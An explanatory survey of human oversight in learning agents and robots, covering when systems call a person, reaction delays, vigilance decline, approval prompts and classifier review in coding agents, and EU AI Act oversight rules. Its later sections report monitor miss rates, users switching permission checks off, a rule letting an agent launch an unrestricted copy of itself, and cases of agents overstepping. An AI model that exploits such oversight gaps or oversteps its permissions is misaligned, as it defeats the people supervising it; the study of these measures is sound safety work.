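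Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions for programmers to dismiss.

When a programmer presses Tab to accept a code suggestion, they both vet the code and correct the model's reward. No suggested code enters the file without their approval. But the reward applies to making the suggestion, which has already interrupted the programmer by the time they reject it.

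Designers also have to decide how to treat a lack of response. In an open-source example of the same idea, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. TAMER would learn nothing when the user doesn't respond, but this system penalises the model even if the programmer has only stepped away. Acceptance is also only a rough measure of quality, since a programmer may accept a suggestion that looks right and find a bug in it later.

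In March 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, its model for coding agents. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model in about five hours if it passes quality checks. A coding agent may change many files before the user responds. Tab's cycle is shorter, at about two hours, but the old model would still handle some 33 million more requests before an update could reach users.

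## Deciding when to call the person

In HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, the person decides when to take over, so they have to watch the robot the whole time. If a program decides when to call them, they can do other work or look after several robots, but they can't correct a mistake unless the program flags it.

### Who runs the gate

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the person decides when to take control and when to give it back. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The driver took control by turning a steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The driver could see the whole road, while the learner received only seven numbers, such as its speed and its distance from the next car in each lane. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react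 to it.

The agent can run the gate instead, as in *ThriftyDAgger*, a 2021 system for robot arms, or a separate monitor can do it, as in *UniIntervene*. The three gates observe different things and return control in different ways:

| Who runs the gate | What the gate uses | What triggers it | When control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person (HG-DAgger) | Everything the person can see | The person judges the situation unsafe | The person presses a button |
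| The agent (ThriftyDAgger) | The agent's observations and its own predictions | The state is unfamiliar, or success looks unlikely | The agent's choice is close to the person's, and its estimated risk is low |
| A separate monitor (UniIntervene) | Camera images, the instruction and the proposed action | Estimated progress stalls or falls | A short recovery sequence ends |

A person-run gate can provide the data for an automatic one. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks to drive and used their disagreement as a measure of doubt. They recorded the doubt each time the person took over, averaged the last quarter of these records to get a threshold, and suggested using it as a gate in future. But if those values are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below it, and the gate would have missed those takeovers.

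*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that uncertainty estimates poorly match people's decisions to intervene, and that a fixed threshold doesn't adapt as the agent improves. Its method trains the gate, which decides when to call the person, to imitate the person's decisions directly. The gate can then adapt, but it may also learn to miss problems that the person missed.

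### The simplest asking rule

Suppose that acting alone causes harm with probability p, the harm costs L, and a question costs c and always prevents the harm. Acting alone then costs p × L on average, so the agent should ask when

p × L > c, which is the same as p > c / L

If lava costs 200 and a question costs 1, the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 1/200, or 0.5%.

The rule depends on the true risk, p, but the agent has only an estimate. An agent that underestimates its risk tenfold compares p/10 with 0.5%, so it doesn't ask until the true risk reaches 5%. Just below that point, it accepts an average loss of nearly 10 to avoid the loss of 1 from asking. An agent that overestimates its risk tenfold starts asking at a true risk of 0.05%, where it accepts a loss of 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. Underestimating can therefore increase the average loss per decision by up to 9,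 and overestimating by at most 0.9. This is a reason to set a low threshold for asking, although low-risk states may be so common that the extra questions add up.

Help doesn't always work. If an answer prevents the harm with probability h, the condition becomes p × h × L > c. With h = 0.5, the threshold in the lava example doubles to 1%, and if the answer always comes too late, asking is never worthwhile. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot's request policy on how helpful past interventions were and how much progress the robot made alone. In missions with human supervisors, the learned policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse.

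Under the rule, an agent risks disaster without asking if the probability is low enough. An agent that faces a 0.4% risk of falling into the lava at each of 100 steps never asks, but has a 33% chance of falling in over the whole run. This is consistent with the rule, because the expected loss of about 66 is less than the total penalty for 100 questions. That risk is unacceptable if no number of saved questions could make up for the harm.

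### A budget of calls

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the user state how often the robot may call the person, so nobody has to assign a numerical value to harm. The system sets thresholds for novelty and risk to match that rate, and the robot calls when either threshold is exceeded.

To measure novelty, Hoque and colleagues train several copies of the policy on different random samples of the person's data. Novelty is the variance of the actions that the copies propose, averaged over the parts of the action. Risk covers states that are familiar but easy to get wrong, such as threading a ring over a peg:

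Risk(s,a) = 1 − Q_G(s,a)

Q_G is the discounted probability that the robot reaches its goal. Because of the discount, the estimated risk rises with distance from the goal, even when success is certain. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has Q_G = 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61 and therefore a risk of 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. A harmless state near the start can therefore be rated riskier than an awkward one near the goal.

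If the budget is 1%, the thresholds for novelty and risk are each set at the 99th percentile of their values in states the robot has already visited. Of 10,000 such states, the 100 most novel and the 100 riskiest would exceed a threshold. Each threshold uses the full budget, so the total calling rate can reach 2%. In the main simulated test, the rate was 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, or 1.94% in total.

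The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and its risk is below the median. This condition is much stricter than the one for calling the person, so control does not flip back and forth.

In that test, the robot had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg. The middle columns cover successful training episodes, and the last shows how often the trained robot succeeded alone:

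| Gate | Interventions per episode | Person's steps per episode | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |

The budget limits the number of calls but not their length. The person controlled 42% of the steps under ThriftyDAgger and 17% under HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger's better result may come partly from extra human data. The extra data can't fully explain it, because the version without novelty also used more human data than HG-DAgger and did worse.

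Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

burden = number of calls × (time lost in switching + person's steps per call)

By the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less than HG-DAgger only if each switch counts as more than about 38 steps. But this formula leaves out the constant watching that HG-DAgger requires. In a study with ten people, each supervising three simulated robots, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. Participants also played a memory game between calls when using ThriftyDAgger, whereas with HG-DAgger they only watched the robots.

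A fixed budget makes it easier to plan someone's working day, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous the job is. If every state carried a 5% risk of lava, the asking rule would require a question in every state, and at 0.1% it would require none. ThriftyDAgger would call the person at roughly the same rate in both cases.

### Asking when progress stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) bases the decision on learning progress. Under its method, SPARQ, the agent asks the person when performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only if some of the question budget remains and a waiting period has passed since the last question. The person answers with a single action, and the agent then resumes control.

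An agent learning to pick up a cube with a simulated arm succeeded 61% of the time without help and 100% of the time with SPARQ. Asking at every opportunity and asking at random also gave 100%. SPARQ used 13.2% of the budget, compared with 26.6% for asking at every opportunity and 12.6% for asking at random. The experiment therefore shows that about half the questions were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that SPARQ chooses when to ask any better than random selection does. Muraleedharan and J H attribute the strong result for random questions to the simple task, in which the agent observes only the cube's two coordinates.

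Stalled progress is a sensible reason to call a teacher, but it is a poor warning of danger because an agent can improve steadily and still be one step from a hazard such as lava.

### A guarantee against catastrophe

Some theorists have looked for a rule for calling the person that is safe even when a mistake is permanent. An agent that learns only by trying things can't guarantee safety here, because an untried action might lead to lasting reward or to ruin. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, add a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current state. They judge the agent by its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. A 99.9% chance at each step gives a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

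The main assumption is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar states. Let μ(s,a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and m(s) the mentor's action there. Then for some constant K,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ K × distance between s and s′

If K is 0.1, using advice from a state 0.05 away changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most half a percentage point. The agent must be able to measure these distances exactly. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without this last condition, an agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

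Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and favours those that have agreed with the mentor. Before it takes a favoured policy's action, it finds the nearest earlier state where it asked the mentor because the state was unfamiliar, and where the mentor chose that action. If that state is too far from the current one, it asks again and copies the mentor's action. It also asks at random occasionally to update its ranking of the candidates.

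Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to decision processes in which the agent must also earn reward. As the run gets longer, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward tends to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The number of questions in a run of T steps grows no faster than about

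T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. In ten dimensions, the run would have to last 10⁴⁴ steps before the limit fell to one question per hundred steps. The growth comes from having to ask near every kind of state. Points 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1 with about ten questions, but a ten-dimensional cube takes about ten billion.

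These are upper limits, and the agent may need far fewer questions in practice, especially if it starts with recorded data. Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that detecting unfamiliar states perfectly is an unsolved problem. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proposes that an agent with no mentor to ask should decline to act when its inputs look unfamiliar. This requires an environment where doing nothing is safe.

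### Automatic help before human help

Most calls during robot training are about lack of progress, and a program can deal with many of them. *UniIntervene* scores a stall from the last eight steps:

risk = (1 − V) × sum of 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − gain in V made i steps ago), for i = 0 to 7

V is the estimated progress towards success, from 0 to 1. If V has been stuck at 0.4 for eight steps, the risk is 0.6 × 0.005 × 5.7 = 0.017. If V has climbed to 0.4 by 0.01 per step, the risk is −0.017. Using the trend keeps the monitor from reacting to every brief dip in V, such as when the robot adjusts its grip. The recovery movements steer the robot towards a promising state that followed a similar difficulty in the system's records.

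Adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL raised average success on five real tasks from 81% to 88% and cut the intervention rate from 34.3% to 14.6%. The paper's headline gain of 8.6% is relative (88/81 = 1.086), and the absolute gain is 7 percentage points. Each task had 20 evaluation attempts, so the difference is 88 successes in 100 instead of 81, which could easily be chance. The reduction in human control is much larger and is based on three training runs.

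*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces live interventions with fixed rules. Its system, AutoSERL, compares the arm's position with a window of points that slides along a single demonstration. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point, the system steers it back to within 5 millimetres, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. These interventions stop permanently once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of them. When Liu and colleagues left the interventions on for a drawer-opening task, success peaked and then declined.

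AutoSERL reached 50 successes in 50 attempts at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. For example, it learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes of training instead of 70. The exception was inserting a USB plug, which took 8 minutes instead of 6. But the objects always started in the same place, which suits AutoSERL because it is built around one recorded path.

UniIntervene's successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns which kind of help to use and when to stop. A scheduler chooses among the agent's own policy, a correction towards a demonstrated path, and a program that carries out a plan for the task. It learns the value of each choice during training, with a penalty for using help, and returns control by choosing the agent's policy. If the scheduler always relied on the program, it would have no data on whether the agent had improved, so the system makes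 the agent work unaided at regular intervals and lengthens these trials as the agent passes them.

Lin and colleagues compared all four methods on five tasks, some of them different from those in the first UniIntervene study:

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control in training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
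| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene no longer succeeded more often than HIL-SERL in this comparison, but it still needed less human control. AutoSERL did worse than in its own paper, and one failure shows why. When the gripper closed without catching a ring, AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path and continued without it, whereas UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again.

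### What the person still contributes

Much of the human work in these systems has moved from training to preparation. For AutoSERL, a person records the demonstration, marks two recovery points on it and labels the outcome of each attempt. UniIntervene needs a store of earlier episodes to pick its recovery targets from. In UniIntervene++, automatic help and the person together controlled 56% of training steps, and nearly all of that control was automatic. When Lin and colleagues removed the program that carries out the plan, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tried this, so someone has to provide that program for each new task.

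Both versions of UniIntervene also keep the person as the safety override. The 0.77% counts only the steps on which the person had control, and somebody has to watch during the other 99.23% for the override to work. The first version's monitor looks for stalls, so a robot moving steadily toward a collision may register as making progress. That version's published procedure relies on the person to notice unsafe and unfamiliar situations.

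### Missed and late alarms

When a person relies on a gate to call them, any failure the gate misses reaches the environment unchecked. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal activity of a robot's neural network. On a real stove task, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. At that detection rate, it would have about a 4% chance of catching ten failures in a row. The sample is tiny, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

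Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on how common and how costly failures are. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates monitors by whether acting on their alarms lowers the expected cost. If 5% of attempts fail and the stove monitor's rates stay the same, in 1,000 attempts it would raise about 36 real alarms and 119 false ones, and miss 14 failures. If an alarm costs 1, a failure costs 200 and every real alarm prevents a failure, the alarms cost 155 and save about 7,300, while the missed failures still cost about 2,700. If a failure costs only 3, the alarms save 109, which is less than the 155 they cost, so switching the monitor off would lower the total cost.

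An alarm must also come early enough. In simulation, the monitor that reads internal activity caught 99% of failures, but half of its alarms came 10 or more steps after the failure had begun. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. This is enough when the robot can recover, for example by picking up a dropped towel, but not when the failure can't be undone, as when a robot enters lava.

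A missed alarm can also mislead the learner. Under RLIF, for example, an unnoticed mistake carries no penalty, so the agent may keep making it. The gate then has to catch it more often.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the gate breaks down. In the tests reported in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a separate monitor detected 61.3% of rule violations, but only 24.8% of cases where a robot got too close to a person. If this monitor crashes, the system halts all actions by default, which could itself cause failures when time is short, according to the paper. Designers face the same choice between stopping and carrying on when nobody answers a call.

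## Human speed, attention and error

A person in the loop takes time to respond, can judge only so many actions a minute, and makes mistakes. Delay matters most when the person has to take over from the agent, while lapses of attention affect both takeover and vetting.

### Eight moves behind

Suppose the agent in the lava grid makes ten moves a second, and the person watching needs 0.8 seconds to recognise a problem and take control. The agent makes eight moves in that time, so the person can prevent a fall only if at least eight harmless moves come between the first visible sign of trouble and the step into the lava.

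A person has far less time to prevent the accident at square 33. An agent that moves down from 34 and then right reaches the lava in 0.2 seconds. Even a person who sees the danger while the agent is still on 34 has only one harmless move in which to react. For the takeover to work, the agent would have to slow to one move every 0.8 seconds.

Takeover can still prevent slower accidents. If the agent heads straight for the lava across ten empty squares, a person who notices on the first or second square can stop it. Takeover is less reliable against random exploratory steps. If an agent walks along a row of lava and moves at random one time in ten, in any of four directions, each move has a 2.5% chance of taking it into the lava. Over eight moves the risk is 18%, so a person who starts to react the instant the agent reaches the edge is still too late nearly one time in five. To be safe, they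 would have to take control whenever the agent came within about eight squares of lava, which in a small grid means steering nearly all the time.

Vetting avoids this limit because the agent stays on square 33 until the person answers, but the waiting slows the agent down. Saunders and colleagues use 0.8 seconds per decision in their cost formula for Pong. At that rate, a person can judge 75 actions a minute, while the agent could make 600.

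### How long drivers need

Real takeovers usually take longer than 0.8 seconds. Much of the evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They count takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. But a driver who has touched the controls may not yet have the car under control, and *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) measured these two stages separately.

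| Data | What the time covers | Mean | Moves at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four car makers, 1,143 takeovers | Request to first deliberate input | 1.14 s | 11 |
| Published studies, 520 cases | Request to first deliberate input | 2.72 s | 27 |
| Visibility experiment, 540 takeovers | Request to pressing the takeover button | 3.12 s | 31 |
| Visibility experiment, 540 takeovers | Request to regaining control | 7.01 s | 70 |

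Takeover times vary widely around these averages. The makers' own means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and those of the published studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues also report that takeover times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the mean. In the visibility experiment, one driver took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

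Drivers are slower to take over the car when they are doing something else. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* (2021), drivers with no other task had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds. Those who were watching videos, reading the news or doing something similar took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds, and then needed at least half a second longer to bring the car back to a safe position.

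*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles in situations that made them drift out of their lane. The takeover requests came only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left the lane, so a driver who waited for the alarm would almost certainly be too late. More warning helps, but Liang and colleagues find that outcomes get worse again when the warning is unnecessarily long, and a driver may take a very early request for a false alarm.

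A person supervising a robot under HG-DAgger gets no request to intervene, so they have to notice the problem before they can react. TAMER's assumed delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds covers only a button press by someone who is already watching. Reaction delay also affects what the agent learns. RLIF penalises the step just before a takeover, but if the person took 0.8 seconds to react and the robot takes ten actions a second, the mistake they noticed was about eight steps earlier.

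### Watching for rare events

People also get worse at noticing things the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research to Mackworth's 1948 laboratory studies, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets over time. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) counts this decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

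Signal detection theory separates two possible explanations. The watcher may become worse at telling danger from safety, or more reluctant to respond. Suppose each moment gives the watcher an impression of danger that can be scored as a number. The scores average 0 in safe moments and 2 in dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the watcher takes over when the score is above 1.

| Watcher | Dangerous moments caught | Safe moments interrupted |
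|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant: takes over only above 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Less perceptive: danger now averages 1 | 50% | 16% |

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes the argument that much of the observed decline in vigilance is a growing reluctance to act, due to motivation and effort. If that is right, a tired supervisor can still see the danger but needs more evidence before acting.

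A supervisor who is reluctant to intervene makes the agent look better than it is. If 100 moments in 1,000 are dangerous, the fresh supervisor takes over in about 227 and the reluctant one in about 70. The intervention rate falls from about 23% to 7% even though the agent hasn't improved. Researchers often treat a falling intervention rate as a sign of learning, so they also need to test the agent without a supervisor, as the HIL-SERL team did.

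Rare dangers can have the same effect on someone who isn't tired. If only 1% of moments are dangerous and the watcher wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, the best threshold in this example is 3.3, at which they catch 10% of the dangers. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold should stay at 1, but the watcher has to keep it there even though 99 of every 100 moments are harmless.

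### Approval prompts in coding agents

Many programmers now do this kind of vetting at work. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, but it pauses before some of these actions until the user approves or refuses. The user sees the proposed command and has to work out what it would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions need approval in its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) does the same for OpenAI's Codex. Both products also have a mode in which a second model answers most of the approval requests.

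| Agent and mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual approval | Reading and searching files, and whatever the user's own rules allow | The user decides |
| Claude Code, auto mode | The same, plus edits inside the project, but minus the user's broadest rules | A classifier decides |
| Codex, default | Reading files, and edits and commands inside a restricted area called a sandbox | The user decides |
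| Codex, Auto-review | The same as in the default mode | A second agent decides |

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of those and refused seven. A person spending ten seconds on each prompt would have needed two hours to review all 720 and find those seven.

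Users often avoid the prompts by writing rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule in June 2026. Many of the rules allow any Python command, and a Python script can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, including one that always let Codex launch another copy of itself with restrictions off.

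Claude Code users do scrutinise plans, rejecting 39% of those it presents, but they reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. This fits the finding in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Most approval prompts therefore concern the kind of decision that people otherwise mostly leave to the agent.

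### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how much experience they have. A turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (at 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

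With experience, many users move from vetting to takeover. They stop approving each step and interrupt when something needs to change. Anthropic suggests that the higher interruption rate reflects active monitoring, but longer turns could also explain it, because each one gives the user more to object to. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a prompt set off about five actions when the classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and about 12 when it rated the user an expert. If experienced users resemble those experts, interruptions fell from about 1% of actions to 0.75%. This comparison is rough, because skill at a task is different from time spent with the product. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session.

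Few of the common reasons for interrupting Claude involve danger. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also can't undo a command that has already run. Takeover suits most coding because most mistakes are reversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions on its public API are irreversible.

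### What an approval rate cannot show

Anthropic's earlier account reports that users approve 93% of prompts, and its later one reports 97%. Neither figure measures how well people review. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed commands are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate, but so does a careless one who refuses 30 at random and catches about one of the dangerous commands.

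To tell them apart, someone has to plant dangerous requests and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

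Requiring both auto mode and the testers to approve a command would have raised the share caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused only six of those.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so an engineer working on a live database might be more careful. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, since it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. In an earlier, more cautious account, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and conceded that auto mode was arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of planted commands that auto mode missed. Even so, the drop from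 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain unless people had stopped reading the prompts closely.

Such errors would mislead any learner that took approval as evidence of safety. Griffith and colleagues' formula, for example, works only if the person is right more than half the time. The testers were right on 13.6% of the planted commands, so more reviews would make the learner more confident that a dangerous command was safe.

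### Guiding a driver that is still learning

Few studies of human guidance during training vary the people as well as the algorithm. In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) had 40 people help a simulated car learn to change lanes and overtake. A person took control by turning the steering wheel more than five degrees, and control returned to the learner after 0.2 seconds without further steering. The further the estimated value of the person's action exceeded that of the learner's own, the more strongly the learner copied it. The copying also weakened as training went on. This was meant to limit the harm from poor guidance.

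Ten of the participants guided the car in two patterns:

| | Continuous | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|
| When the person watched | All 500 episodes | 30 of every 100 episodes |
| Steps under human control | 25.0% | 14.9% |
| Average reward in unguided episodes | −0.26 | −0.42 |

The car improved sooner with continuous guidance, but its final rewards were at the same level, and the difference in the last row was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Participants found intermittent guidance less work. This is encouraging, given how attention fades, but it depends on the simulator, because the person's screens were off during the other 70 episodes and crashes did no harm.

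Wu and colleagues also conclude that their method makes no particular demands on skill, but their data don't fully support this. Cars guided by ten practised people earned an average reward of −0.21 (standard deviation 0.14), while cars guided by ten unpractised people earned −0.48 (standard deviation 0.17). The paper reports p = 0.11 for this difference, but an ordinary t-test gives about 0.001 if the standard deviations describe variation among the people in each group. A comparison of five licensed with five unlicensed drivers also found no significant difference, but a test on groups that small could easily miss one.

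In another test, 15 new participants helped cars that had already learned to drive. While people were helping, three training methods earned nearly the same reward, from 1.02 to 1.06. Over the next 20 episodes, without help, the averages were 0.92, 0.76 and 0.19. The method with the lowest average used the person's actions to update its value estimates but never trained its policy to follow them.

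### What observers think the agent has learned

A supervisor deciding when to step in also has to guess what the agent has learned. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of learning agents and asked them to explain what was happening. Nine gave interviews, and another 34 answered questions about a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine. The 34 judged overall progress fairly well, recognizing that the cleaning robot was ahead early and that the arm overtook it later.

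Their explanations were less reliable. In the interviews, one person thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though its reward did not include safety. Others described it as memorising dangerous squares or weighing up which row to try next, but it was a Q-learner that only updated its action values. In the larger study, people explicitly mentioned machine learning mechanisms in only eight cases. The questions probably encouraged people to explain the agent in human terms, since the interviewers asked about its "brain" and the questionnaire asked what goals and knowledge the robot had.

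Such a misunderstanding could delay a takeover. A supervisor who has watched the agent walk past the lava several times may relax, believing that the agent has learned to avoid it, although a random exploratory move can still send the agent in. Hilpert and colleagues did not test this, because their observers could not intervene.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two people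 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article does not set a maximum response time or a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A stop button could therefore work as designed but fail to prevent an accident that takes half a second.

These duties do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026 (on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

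## The designs compared: control, learning speed and human effort

Researchers have rarely tested more than two of the four designs on the same task with the same people, so any overall comparison has to combine separate experiments with reasoning about how each design works. The table sets out the main differences. Its figure for human time per demonstration comes from *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), which reports about 48 seconds on a robot arm, including resetting the scene.

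| | Acting first | Vetting | Takeover | Reward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word on an action? | The person, except in shared control, where the copilot does | The reviewer | The person while steering, otherwise the agent | The agent |
| Can the person stop a first mistake? | Yes, on steps where the agent must follow them | Yes, if they recognise it | Only if they also react in time | No |
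| What does one input convey? | A good action, or a whole run of them | Whether one proposed action is acceptable | A better action, and a sign that something was going wrong | How good the recent behaviour was |
| How long does one input take? | About 48 seconds for a robot demonstration | About 0.8 seconds in Pong | Often a few seconds of steering, plus constant watching | Under a second for a button press, plus constant watching |
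| What limits the agent's skill? | The person's skill, unless the agent also learns from rewards | The best policy that the reviewer allows | The person's skill, unless the agent also learns from rewards | The person's judgement, unless the environment also gives rewards |
| What remains when the person leaves? | The policy and any recordings | The policy, and a Blocker if someone has trained one | The policy, including learned recoveries | The policy, and often a model of the person's ratings |

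### How many dangerous actions get through

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are dangerous. Without a reviewer, all 100 dangerous actions reach the environment. A reviewer who misses 2% of them lets 2 through and, at 0.8 seconds per action, takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to check all 10,000.

The result depends heavily on the miss rate. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, and at that rate 86 of the 100 would get through. Reviewers also block some safe actions. A reviewer who wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,900 safe proposals stops 99 of them, along with 98 dangerous ones. If every block carries a penalty, about half of the agent's penalties are for safe proposals.

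Under takeover, the supervisor also needs time to react. If half of the 100 dangers develop too quickly to stop, those 50 get through, plus one more because the supervisor misses 2% of the rest. If the person acts first on every step, none of the agent's dangerous proposals run, but the person can still make mistakes. Someone who makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 actions would make 10 in 10,000.

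Under reward correction, how many of the 100 dangerous mistakes get through depends on how similar they are. If they are all the same mistake and the agent stops making it after five criticisms, only five get through, but if they are unrelated, all 100 do.

### Steering the agent's choices or changing its rewards

Someone who gives feedback also has some control over the agent, and how much depends on how the learner uses it. In 2010, Knox and Stone compared their eight ways of adding TAMER feedback to ordinary reinforcement learning in Mountain Car, running each at least 30 times for 500 episodes. The feedback came from models of two of their 19 trainers, one whose agent had performed near the middle of the group and one whose agent had done best.

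With both models, biasing the choice of action earned the most reward over the whole run, and sharing control earned the second most. These two were the only methods to earn more than an agent that always followed the best trainer's model. The benefit went beyond faster early learning, since plain Sarsa, even after 1,000 episodes, fell short of the level that nearly all the successful methods had reached by 500.

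Converting the feedback into potential-based rewards had the least effect of the eight methods. Knox and Stone suggest that people's feedback mostly carries information about which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better, which is the information a potential requires.

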